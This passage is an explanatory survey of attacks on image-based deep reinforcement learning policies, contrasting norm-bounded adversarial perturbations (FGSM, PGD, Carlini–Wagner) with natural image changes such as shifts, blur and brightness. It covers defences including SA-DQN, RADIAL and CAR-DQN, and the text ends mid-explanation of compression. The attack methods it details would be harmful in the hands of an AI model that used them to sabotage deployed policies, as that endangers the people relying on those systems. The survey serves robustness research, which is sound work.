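# Natural and adversarial perturbations as attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies

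## Policies that act on images, and two ways to disturb what they see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, which lets the program work directly from images, such as a video game screen or the view from a car's front camera. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next.

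A policy can play a game at superhuman level and still fail when its input image changes slightly. Some damaging changes, called adversarial perturbations, are calculated to work against the policy. Others, called natural perturbations, are ordinary changes made without any such calculation, such as a little blur, compression artifacts, a brighter screen or a moved camera. Researchers disagree about which kind is the more serious threat, partly because of how they measure the size of a change and the harm it does.

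### How a policy turns pixels into an action

Much of the research uses old Atari games, of which Pong, with two paddles and a ball, is the easiest to picture. Researchers run these games in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for it, the player in Pong gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. A game runs to 21 points, so the final score lies between −21 and +21.

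The agent is the program that plays the game. The state is the full situation in the game at a given moment, an action is one of six joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a loop in which the agent picks an action, the emulator updates the game, and the agent receives a new screen image and a reward. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each reduced by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Later rewards matter because a move can take thousands of steps to affect the score.

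The central object in their method is the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. It obeys a simple identity, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q, and training moves its estimates towards the right-hand side of the equation. The network has one output per action, so a single pass estimates the value of every action. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

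Small disturbances can have a large effect at that last step, because the outputs vary smoothly with the image but the policy picks only one action. Suppose the network gives "up" a value of 0.52 and "down" a value of 0.50. A perturbation can reverse the paddle's direction while barely changing either estimate, as long as it more than closes the 0.02 gap.

The network receives a processed version of the game screen. A raw Atari frame is 210 by 160 pixels in colour. Mnih and colleagues convert it to grey, shrink it to 110 by 84, and crop out an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. Then they stack the last four processed frames. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going, while several frames together reveal its approximate velocity, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 brightness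 values. The policy gets no list of objects or ball coordinates, so anyone who can change those values can change all the information it uses to choose an action.

### Changing the observation without changing the game

An observation perturbation changes what the policy receives but not the true state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) gives the usual formal definition. An adversary replaces the true state s with ν(s), and the policy chooses its action from ν(s), but the environment still transitions from s. The paper gives the example of a car that drives into a wall because a GPS error makes it plan its route from the wrong location.

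*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sorts attacks by whether they disturb the observations, the actions or the dynamics of the environment. Making the car heavier, for example, changes the dynamics. The agent's observations are still accurate, but the same action now has a different result. The dispute over natural and adversarial perturbations concerns only the observations.

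Even so, a false observation can have lasting effects. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a policy's wrong action changes the true state and leaves the agent in a worse position, even if the next image is accurate. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Pong. At step 84, when the ball is close to the agent's side, a small perturbation changes the action from "up" to "down", and the paddle moves away from the ball. Later images may be accurate, but the paddle now has farther to go, and the agent eventually misses. Perturbing the image at step 25 instead, when the ball is far away, does no harm.

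Atari set-ups add to the effect. The emulator repeats each action for several frames, so a bad choice lasts longer than one frame. A frame altered before stacking also stays in the input for the next few decisions.

Lin and colleagues attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another. Across five Atari games, they reduced the agent's reward as much as an attacker who perturbed every frame, with a quarter as many attacks. Harm is thus better measured by the reward the agent loses by the end of a game than by the number of wrong actions it takes, since most of those actions may not matter.

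### Norms, budgets and access

A norm measures the size of a perturbation by turning the difference between two images into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the images. A norm-bounded attack must keep the perturbation's norm within a budget, written ε (epsilon). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to one grey level.

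The norm determines how the attacker can change the image. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared all three norms at matched budgets and found that the ℓ1 attack did the most damage for a given ε. For a DQN with 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, an ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by 0.001. The matched ℓ1 budget limits the total change to 28,224 × 0.001, or about 28, so the attacker can instead turn about 28 values from black to white.

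Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can use them to calculate which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker lacks these, but can train another policy on the same game, compute perturbations against that policy, and apply them to the target. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, these perturbations still lowered scores significantly in most games, though less so the less the attacker knew about how the target had been trained.

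Besides knowledge, an attacker needs a way to alter the policy's input, frame after frame, while the game runs. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) counts this among the strong assumptions behind adversarial research. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume a worst case in which the attacker has access to the policy, its defences and the true state at every step. By contrast, Korkmaz's natural changes require no information about the Q-network, its training or the states it visits. Something still has to change the image, but a badly mounted camera could do so without an attacker.

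### Two ways to lose at Pong

Huang and colleagues give an example of an adversarial perturbation in which the ball is travelling towards the agent's side and the DQN's highest-valued action is a good one. When they add a tiny ℓ∞ perturbation computed from the network, the agent misses the ball. The original and perturbed inputs are identical when converted to 8-bit images.

In many of their tests, a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, cut the policy's score by half or more. But an attacker using so small a perturbation would need to alter the numbers that go into the network, because rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the change.

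One natural perturbation in the same game shifts the whole image two pixels horizontally and one pixel vertically. The ball and paddles keep their positions relative to one another, and the shift is not calculated from the policy. Korkmaz applied it to a standard-trained policy, meaning one trained without any defence against perturbations. The policy lost every point, with an average score of −21.0 over ten runs.

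The two examples are small in different senses. A change of a quarter of a grey level is tiny in the ℓ∞ norm, but a two-pixel shift is very large, because pixels at the edge of the ball jump from the brightness of the ball to that of the background. A proof that a policy keeps its action within a budget of 1/255 therefore does not cover the shift. Surviving the shift is also little evidence that the policy would withstand a pattern computed pixel by pixel.

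Huang and colleagues also give an ℓ1 example that fits neither type of perturbation very well. In it, the attack makes the best use of its budget by drawing a fake second ball below the real one. This perturbation is norm-bounded, but it changes what the image appears to show.

### Measuring the damage

Raw scores don't compare across games. Under one adversarial attack, Korkmaz reports average scores of −20.8 in Pong, 15 in BankHeist and 4,090 in TimePilot, and those figures alone don't say which policy suffered most. She therefore uses a normalised measure, the impact:

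impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − minimum score)

The clean score is the policy's score when its observations are unperturbed, and the minimum is the lowest possible score in the game. An impact of 0 means the policy loses no score, and an impact of 1 means its score falls to the minimum.

In Pong, a policy that wins every point has a clean score of 21, and the minimum is −21. The attack lowers the score to −20.8, so its impact is (21 − (−20.8)) / (21 − (−21)) = 41.8/42 ≈ 0.995. The two-pixel shift has an impact of 42/42 = 1. For the other two games, Korkmaz reports impacts of 0.982 in BankHeist and 0.567 in TimePilot, so the BankHeist policy lost nearly all of its score, while the TimePilot policy kept a fair part.

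Impact has a ceiling of 1, which perturbations in Pong reach or nearly reach. The difference between 0.995 and 1 is a fifth of a point in a 21-point game, well within the error margin of 0.014 that Korkmaz gives for the attack. When two perturbations both destroy a policy, their impacts don't show which is stronger. The formula also doesn't account for how visible a perturbation was or how much access it required.

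### The question in dispute

Zhang and colleagues restrict their adversary to a set of allowed observations around the true state, B(s). They say this set usually contains neighbouring states, such as readings within a sensor's known error. For images, researchers have mostly defined the set as everything within a norm budget. Much of the disagreement is about whether those are the right altered images to require a policy to withstand before calling it robust.

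Most of the direct evidence comparing the two kinds of perturbation comes from Korkmaz's experiments, and Sun and colleagues later tested her image changes against newer defences. Zhang and colleagues want a policy to withstand the worst observation within a stated bound, because a policy that can't handle errors of that size may fail catastrophically. Korkmaz argues that ordinary image changes can reduce a policy's reward as much as adversarial ones, or more, while looking closer to the original, and that a norm bound is therefore the wrong measure of robustness. Sun and colleagues are more concerned about realistic images that change the facts a decision depends on, such as a crosswalk scene with the pedestrian removed.

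## The case for defending against norm-bounded perturbations

Nobody can list every way a sensor might err or an attacker might alter an image. A norm budget instead defines an exact set of images to defend against, such as every image that differs from the true one by at most one grey level per pixel. If a policy chooses the same action for every image in the set, neither random noise nor an attack within the budget can change that action. Researchers can search the set for damaging images, train the policy against them, and sometimes prove that the set contains none.

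Worst-case perturbations can do much more damage than random noise within the same budget. Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; the policy reads numerical measurements instead of images. It scored 3,168 on average when undisturbed, 2,915 under random noise, and 734 under the strongest attack within the same budget as the noise. Defending against the worst case therefore also protects against the noise, but noise alone would hardly justify the effort. The stricter standard makes sense if an attacker may be searching for a damaging image, or if a single rare error could be catastrophic.

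### Searching for the worst image

Near any given image, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear function, in which each pixel contributes its brightness times a fixed weight. Suppose again that a DQN in Pong values "up" at 0.52 and "down" at 0.50, and that the weights linking its 28,224 input values to the gap between these two values have absolute values that add up to 10. An attacker who moves every input value by ε in the direction that favors "down" then changes the gap by 10ε. When ε is 1/255, this is about 0.039, almost twice the 0.02 needed to reverse the choice.

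Random noise changes the gap far less because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical change is smaller by a factor of √28,224, or 168. This change is about 0.0002, too small to alter the policy's choice.

The fast gradient sign method finds the harmful direction in a single calculation. Huang and colleagues brought it from image classification to policies in 2017. For a DQN it works as follows:

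1. Run the image through the network and note the action with the highest Q-value.
2. Turn the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher values larger shares. The DQN's final choice of action is no use here, since it stays constant under almost every tiny change and so has a gradient of zero.
3. Define a cost J that rises as the probability of the preferred action falls.
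4. Calculate the gradient of J, which shows for every pixel whether brightening it raises or lowers the cost.
5. Move every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the cost.

In symbols, the perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, θ stands for the network's weights and y for the action probabilities. If the network really were linear, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget could do more.

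Real networks bend, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each:

sᵏ⁺¹ = Proj [ sᵏ + h · sign(∇J(sᵏ)) ]

Here h is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Zhang and colleagues attacked their Atari agents with ten steps per frame. They also tried fifty steps on their most robust agents, and the scores did not fall any further.

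The usual Atari version of PGD is untargeted, so any change of action counts as success, even one that helps the agent. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that some attacks raised scores in Freeway, probably because the original action was not the best one. They took this as a sign that the attack is weak. A good score under PGD shows that one search found no perturbation that sharply lowers the score, and a better search might find one.

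The Carlini–Wagner formulation turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that alters the action. Korkmaz writes the version for Q-values as

minimise ‖ŝ − s‖ₚ subject to argmaxₐ Q(s, a) ≠ argmaxₐ Q(ŝ, a)

where s is the original image and the search for ŝ stays within a ball around it. In the linear Pong example, the answer in the ℓ∞ norm is 0.02/10 = 0.002, or half a grey level. The result is a distance for each frame, which shows how close the policy is to a different choice. It doesn't show how much reward that choice would cost.

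### The worst case as a decision problem

To reason about reward over a whole game, Zhang and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. Adding the adversary ν and its allowed observations B(s) gives what they call a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the strongest adversary satisfies a variant of the Bellman equation:

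V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here ŝ is the false observation, p is the transition probability and R is the reward. Applying the equation repeatedly converges to the correct values, so any given policy has a definite worst-case value.

Finding the best policy is harder, because an SA-MDP need not have a policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove this and give an example with three states. The first action earns reward only in the first state, and the second action earns it only in the other two. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy is worth 100 in every state, but an adversary that can make any state look like any other reduces this to 0 by always prompting the wrong action. Choosing at random is worth 50 in every state, with or without the adversary. Always taking the second action is worth 0 in the first state and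 100 in the other two, so neither of these two policies is better in every state.

That result seemed to imply a conflict between robustness and ordinary performance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such conflicts are rare in practice. If no image in B(s) changes which action is truly best, the optimal policy for the undisturbed game is also the optimal robust policy. They support this assumption with a theorem showing that exceptions occur only near unusual states, such as those where two actions tie for best. The assumption is easy to accept in Pong with a budget of one grey level, which is too small to move the ball in the image. It fails in the three-state example, where the adversary can replace one state with another. The argument therefore depends on B(s) being small enough that the image still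 shows the true state of the game.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes training the policy and an adversary in alternation. Learned adversaries have exposed weaknesses that earlier attacks missed. In Hopper tests reported in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an undefended policy scored 756 under the strongest of the older attacks and 79 under a learned adversary.

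### Training a policy to keep its action

Zhang and colleagues found that attacking an agent during training, so that it learns from the altered images, mostly failed as a defence. A DQN trained on Pong with half its frames under attack scored only 10.1 in undisturbed play, and PGD attacks still reduced its score to −21.

They propose a penalty instead, and justify it with a bound on lost value. Under the strongest adversary, no state loses more than

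α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where D is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical action probabilities to 1 for no overlap, and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|. The constant is enormous. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no state can be worth more than 100. The bound is informative only when action probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. For a DQN, which picks a single action, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees no loss if the action never changes and is useless if it ever does. Its practical value is as a reason to train for unchanged actions.

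The resulting method, SA-DQN, adds this term to the usual training loss:

Σₛ max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) ], −c }

Here a\* is the action the network prefers on the true image, and c is a small margin. In the linear Pong example, "down" starts 0.02 behind "up" and the worst perturbation adds 0.039, so "down" finishes 0.019 ahead. Training reduces that lead until "up" is ahead by c even on the worst image, either by widening the original gap or by making it less sensitive to the pixels. If the weights added up to 4 instead of 10, a budget of 1/255 could change the gap by only 0.016, and "up" would still lead.

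For a linear function, that sum is a proof. A deep network has no exact formula for the worst image, so SA-DQN comes in two versions. One searches for that image with PGD, and underestimates the penalty if the search misses it. The other uses convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds to calculate an upper limit on the penalty. Only an upper limit can certify that an action will not change.

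Oikarinen and colleagues build their method, RADIAL, on interval bound propagation, which obtains such limits with little computation. It replaces each pixel's value with the range the budget allows and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, both pixels are at 0.5 and the budget is 0.1. The lowest result is −1, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, and the highest is 0, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. The next layer then works with the range from −1 to 0. The last layer gives a lower and an upper limit on each action's Q-value. These limits can be wider than necessary, because there may be no single image that pushes all the units to their extremes at once.

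If the lower limit for the chosen action lies above the upper limits of all the others, no perturbation within the budget can change the choice. RADIAL trains the network to separate the ranges. Its full loss is κ · L(standard) + (1 − κ) · L(adv), where κ sets the balance between ordinary performance and robustness, and

L(adv) = average of Σ_y Qdiff(s, y) · Ovl(s, y, ε)

Qdiff(s, y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))

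Ovl(s, y, ε) = max(0, Qupper(s, y, ε) − Qlower(s, a, ε) + ½ Qdiff(s, y))

The chosen action is a, and y runs over the alternatives. Say the chosen action, "up", has a value of 1.0 and a lower limit of 0.7, while "down" has a value of 0.6 and an upper limit of 0.8. The value difference is 0.4, the overlap plus its margin is 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the product is 0.12. A third action, "stay", has a value of 0.98 and an upper limit of 1.28. Its overlap plus margin is larger, at 0.59, but the value difference is only 0.02, so it adds about 0.012 to the loss. Confusing two almost equally good actions barely hurts the player, and RADIAL puts little weight on preventing it.

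Later methods change what the network learns about value. WocaR-DQN, as Li and colleagues describe it, estimates the worst-case value of an action and combines it with the ordinary learning target. Their own method, CAR-DQN, addresses a different problem. Ordinary Q-learning reduces the average error in the Bellman equation, which can be small even when errors are large on images very close to the ones the agent usually sees. They construct an example in which a Q-function is arbitrarily close to optimal on average, yet nearly every state has a neighbour where the agent chooses a bad action. Keeping the largest error small prevents this in their example.

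The largest error over all states is impossible to compute, so CAR-DQN approximates it on each training batch:

L = Σᵢ αᵢ · max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Q′(s′ᵢ, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ) |

Q′ is a periodically updated copy of the network. The weights αᵢ (unrelated to the constant α above) give more influence to examples with larger errors. Li and colleagues also tried equal weights while keeping the search for the worst ŝ. In the game RoadRunner, that version scored 36,760 under attack, compared with 48,230 for the full method and 0 for a DQN trained on the ordinary average error. Most of the protection in that game thus came from the search over perturbed images, and the weighting improved it further.

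### How defended agents score under attack

Li and colleagues compared these methods on four Atari games. The defended agents were all trained with a perturbation limit of 1/255, then attacked with ten-step PGD at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. The table gives average scores over 50 games, using the convex-relaxation versions of SA-DQN and CAR-DQN. The last column gives the action certification rate, which is the share of actions during play for which the bounds prove that no perturbation within 1/255 changes the choice.

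| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD 1/255 | PGD 3/255 | PGD 5/255 | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.6 | 1.000 |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.898 |
| | CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.986 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 27.7 | 1.000 |
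| | RADIAL | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 0.998 |
| | CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 0.981 |
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,317.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,236.0 | 1,232.2 | 1,208.8 | 1,029.8 | 0.991 |
| | RADIAL | 1,341.8 | 1,341.8 | 1,346.4 | 1,092.6 | 0.982 |
| | CAR-DQN | 1,349.6 | 1,347.6 | 1,332.0 | 1,191.0 | 0.974 |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 41,492 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
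| | SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 | 0.819 |
| | RADIAL | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 | 0.994 |
| | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 | 0.760 |

When the attack changes each pixel by at most one grey level, it ruins the standard agent's performance in every game but barely affects the defended agents. This is the best evidence for the norm-bounded approach, and it comes from more than one laboratory. Oikarinen and colleagues had earlier measured a score of 44,300 for SA-DQN in RoadRunner under the same limit, close to the 44,960 here.

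The defences also do little harm to scores in undisturbed play. SA-DQN scores about four points lower than the standard agent in Freeway and somewhat lower in BankHeist, but CAR-DQN roughly matches or beats the standard agent in every game. Some of the gains may come from extra training, since the defended agents started from a standard agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps.

Results vary more when perturbations exceed the training budget. In RoadRunner at 5/255, RADIAL loses half its score and CAR-DQN about two thirds. The choice of attack matters more at these sizes too. Li and colleagues ran a second attack, MinBest, which also lowers the probability of the preferred action. RADIAL's Pong score at 5/255 is a perfect 21.0 under PGD but 4.9 under MinBest.

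Scoring well under attack is different from being provably robust. CAR-DQN has the best RoadRunner score at 1/255, yet about a quarter of its actions there are not certified. SA-DQN's actions in Pong are all certified at 1/255, but its score falls to −19.6 at 5/255, where the certificates no longer apply.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised a test called the greedy worst-case reward. At every step, it uses the bounds to list the actions that some perturbation might cause, and makes the agent take the one with the lowest estimated value. SA-DQN scored 0 on this test in RoadRunner, compared with 44,300 under PGD. An undefended agent trained with another algorithm, A3C, scored a perfect 21 in Pong under PGD at 1/255 but −21 on the worst-case test. Because the bounds may include actions that no perturbation can actually cause, these low scores don't prove that a ruinous attack exists, but they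 show that the PGD results can't rule one out.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that a policy's action on one image will stay the same under perturbations within one budget, which helps little if the action was bad. Zhang and colleagues could combine certificates into a guaranteed score in a simple case such as Pong, where they could certify every frame of play. They consider this impossible for most tasks because the environment and its rewards are too complex. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common label "certified defense" for their kind of training because the training can't provide certificates for data nobody has checked.

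The set itself also excludes many ordinary changes. Take a row of six pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, with a bright ball two pixels wide on a dark background:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| One level brighter | 51 | 51 | 201 | 201 | 51 | 51 |
| Change | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Shifted one pixel right | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
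| Change | 0 | 0 | −150 | 0 | +150 | 0 |

Brightening the row by one level changes every pixel but stays within a budget of 1/255. Shifting it by one pixel leaves four of the six pixels unchanged, but changes the two at the edges of the ball by 150 times the budget. In a full image, a one-pixel shift exceeds the budget at every edge where neighbouring pixels differ by more than one brightness level. The certificate therefore does not cover even a one-pixel shift, or the larger shift in Pong. Korkmaz reports that defended policies can perform worse under such changes than undefended ones.

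Raising the budget to 150/255, enough to include this shift, doesn't solve the problem. An attacker with that budget could also erase the ball by turning both bright pixels to 50, because moving the ball by one pixel and deleting it are changes of the same size in the ℓ∞ norm. No policy could then be expected to choose correctly.

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and warn that terms such as "certified defense" can mislead non-experts into relying on these methods too much. They also propose keeping the method but changing the set of perturbations it covers. Rotation, contrast and brightness each depend on one or two numbers, such as an angle, and a verifier could bound the network's output over a range of angles much as it does over a range of pixel values. Such a proof would cover only the kinds of change that somebody had thought to include, so the original problem of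 listing them would partly return.

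## The case for testing policies with ordinary image changes

A one-pixel shift far exceeds a norm budget of 1/255, yet a person watching the game might not notice it. Korkmaz bases her case on such changes. An image with 28,224 values is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and any change to the image moves the point in some direction. She calls a direction "high-sensitivity" if moving along it sharply lowers a policy's reward while the image still looks much the same. Adversarial attacks compute such directions. Korkmaz argues that these directions are so common that simple image edits also move images along them, without any access to the policy, and that norm-bounded tests miss these cases.

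She claims, based on experiments on Atari games, that ordinary image changes reduce a policy's reward about as much as a leading adversarial attack does, or more, often while leaving the image looking closer to the original. She also claims that adversarially trained policies are more fragile under such changes than policies trained without any defence.

She says she aims to expose a trade-off more than to propose a new attack. She argues that researchers have studied worst-case perturbations heavily without working out the drawbacks of that focus, and that this could bias later research.

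### Earlier work on images and policies

Vision researchers had already made a similar distinction between ordinary and worst-case faults. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) proposed two standard tests for image classifiers, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, which measure performance under common image faults instead of adversarial ones. Other researchers had found that small rotations and shifts also cause classifiers to make mistakes.

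Korkmaz applied the idea to game-playing policies in *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* (2021). She changed the rotation, brightness, contrast and compression of Atari images, and concluded that policies defended with the training method of Zhang and colleagues were more sensitive to these changes than standard-trained policies. She also predicted that the defended policies would struggle in environments designed to test generalisation to situations not met in training, but she ran no experiments in those environments.

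Korkmaz's 2023 paper adds shifts, perspective changes and blur, and a second defence, RADIAL. It also compares the ordinary changes with an adversarial attack, in lost reward and in how different the images look. Korkmaz recounts that, between her earlier paper and this one, she found that policies share adversarial directions across states, games and training algorithms. If different networks share the same weaknesses, an attacker may not need to know which network is playing.

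Robustness research still concentrates on other kinds of disturbance. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, note that few studies consider changes to the environment's state, which occur naturally for robots and other embodied agents. Korkmaz addresses a related but separate problem, since her changes alter only the image, not the environment.

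### What counts as a high-sensitivity direction

Korkmaz's definition combines a limit on how different the image may look with a minimum loss of reward. Let ξ(s, π) be the change made to the image s, where π is the policy. Then ξ is an (ε, δ)-high-sensitivity direction function if

P(s, s + ξ(s, π)) ≤ ε for every state s

and

expected return acting on s + ξ(s, π) < δ · expected return acting on s

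P is a perceptual distance, which is smaller for images that look more alike. Here ε therefore limits the difference in appearance, whereas in a norm budget it limits the change in pixel values. δ limits the fraction of its normal return that the policy can still earn after the change. If δ is 0.1 and a policy normally earns 1,000 points, the change must push its average below 100.

The same δ corresponds to different impacts in different games. Ignoring discounting, a δ of 0.1 means an impact above 0.9 in a game whose lowest score is 0. In Pong, the lowest score is −21, so the score of a policy that normally wins 21–0 only has to fall below 2.1, which is an impact of about 0.45.

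In this first definition, ξ may depend on the policy, so the definition covers adversarial attacks. She also defines a stricter version, called a fixed high-sensitivity direction function, which may depend on the image but not on the policy. The same function must meet both conditions for every policy in a set Π.

The definition makes sense for sets of trained policies that rely on what they see. A policy that ignores the screen and moves at random earns the same return under any image change, so no function could qualify if Π included such a policy. Korkmaz leaves Π general and gives no numerical values for ε and δ, so her definitions describe the kind of weakness she is looking for but don't set a threshold for it.

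"Fixed" means that the same rule applies to every frame, though the pixel changes it produces can differ. When the function shifts the image, ξ(s) is the shifted image minus the original, so it depends on where the ball and paddles are.

### Measuring a change over a whole game

Korkmaz's probing algorithm plays a game under a given change and records the reward and the average difference in appearance. At each step t it works as follows:

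1. Apply the change to the image of the true state, giving sₜ + ξ(sₜ, π).
2. Take the action the policy prefers on the changed image.
3. Advance the game from the true state sₜ with that action.
4. Measure the perceptual distance between the original and changed images, and add it to a running total.
5. Add the reward to the score.

The algorithm returns the total reward and the average distance per step. It measures distance with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which feeds both images to a neural network and compares the activations in several layers.

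Adversarial and ordinary changes go through the same loop. In step 1, an adversarial attack requires a calculation on the policy's network at every frame, while a rotation just turns the image by a set angle. Korkmaz plays each condition ten times, using policies trained with double Q-learning, a variant of DQN.

The loop measures a change but doesn't search for one. It lists ε and δ among its inputs, but no step uses them. It also doesn't check the first condition of the definition exactly. Suppose ε is 0.03 and the distances over three frames are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03. The average is 0.03, which is within the limit, but the definition requires every frame to stay within the limit, and the second frame exceeds it.

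The average also depends on which screens the policy reaches during the game. Two image changes may lead the policy to make different moves and reach different screens, so the algorithm may compare distances averaged over different sets of images.

### Six ordinary changes

Korkmaz calls her natural directions "semantic" changes, meaning recognisable operations such as rotating or brightening an image. She does not mean that they alter the facts of the game, although some can at certain settings.

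The change in brightness and contrast is a straight-line formula applied to each pixel:

ŝ(i, j) = α · s(i, j) + β

Here s(i, j) is the original brightness at position (i, j), α stretches or compresses the differences between pixels, and β brightens or darkens the whole image. For the game James Bond she uses α = 0.9 and β = 20. On a scale from 0 to 255, a background with brightness 50 becomes 65, while a ball with brightness 200 stays the same. The picture loses a little contrast but remains easy to read.

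Her River Raid setting, α = 2.4 and β = −275, is far harsher. On the same scale, 50 becomes −155 and 100 becomes −35. If the program sets values below zero to zero, as ordinary image formats require, everything darker than about 115 turns black. An object of brightness 100 on a background of 50 then disappears, which is arguably more than an ordinary brightness change.

A perspective transform imitates a view from a slightly different angle. To fill position (i, j) in the new image, it looks up a position in the old one:

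i′ = (Γ₁₁i + Γ₁₂j + Γ₁₃) / (Γ₃₁i + Γ₃₂j + Γ₃₃)

j′ = (Γ₂₁i + Γ₂₂j + Γ₂₃) / (Γ₃₁i + Γ₃₂j + Γ₃₃)

The movement of the image's four corners determines the nine numbers in Γ. The division makes the displacement vary across the image. For example, if an 84 by 84 image has positions numbered from 0 to 83, and Γ₁₁ = Γ₂₂ = Γ₃₃ = 1, Γ₃₁ = 0.0003 and the rest are 0, then position (40, 40) shows what was at about (39.5, 39.5), a displacement of two thirds of a pixel. Position (0, 0) doesn't move, while the opposite corner moves by about three pixels. Korkmaz measures the size of a perspective transform by the largest distance any corner moves, so this one has a size of about 3.

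On a flat game screen, such a transform is a reasonable stand-in for a tilted camera, but in a street scene, a real camera movement would shift nearby objects more than distant ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, therefore built the geometry of the scene into their image changes to make them more like real-world faults.

Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the k × k square around it. Suppose a ball is a 2 × 2 square of brightness 200 on a background of 50, and k is 3. The window around any ball pixel contains all four bright pixels and five dark ones, so the median is 50 and the ball disappears. A blur that took the average would set the ball's pixels to (4 × 200 + 5 × 50)/9, or about 117, and leave a grey smudge.

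Korkmaz writes that other kinds of blur, such as Gaussian or defocus blur, fall in the same frequency band as median blur, but this example shows that they can still differ in what they leave on the screen. Whether median blur removes anything important from a game depends on how many pixels the game's objects occupy. If it erases the ball, the policy's failure is weak evidence of fragility, because the image no longer contains what the policy needs.

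Formats such as JPEG save space using the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block of pixels as an average plus a set of waves, from broad to fine. The compressor then stores the fine waves coarsely or drops them, which produces compression artifacts. For example, four pixels at an edge with values 50, 50, 200 and 200 equal an average of 125 plus a broad wave and a fine wave (the middle wave is zero here). Without the fine wave, the values become 34.5, 87.5, 162.5 and 215.5.

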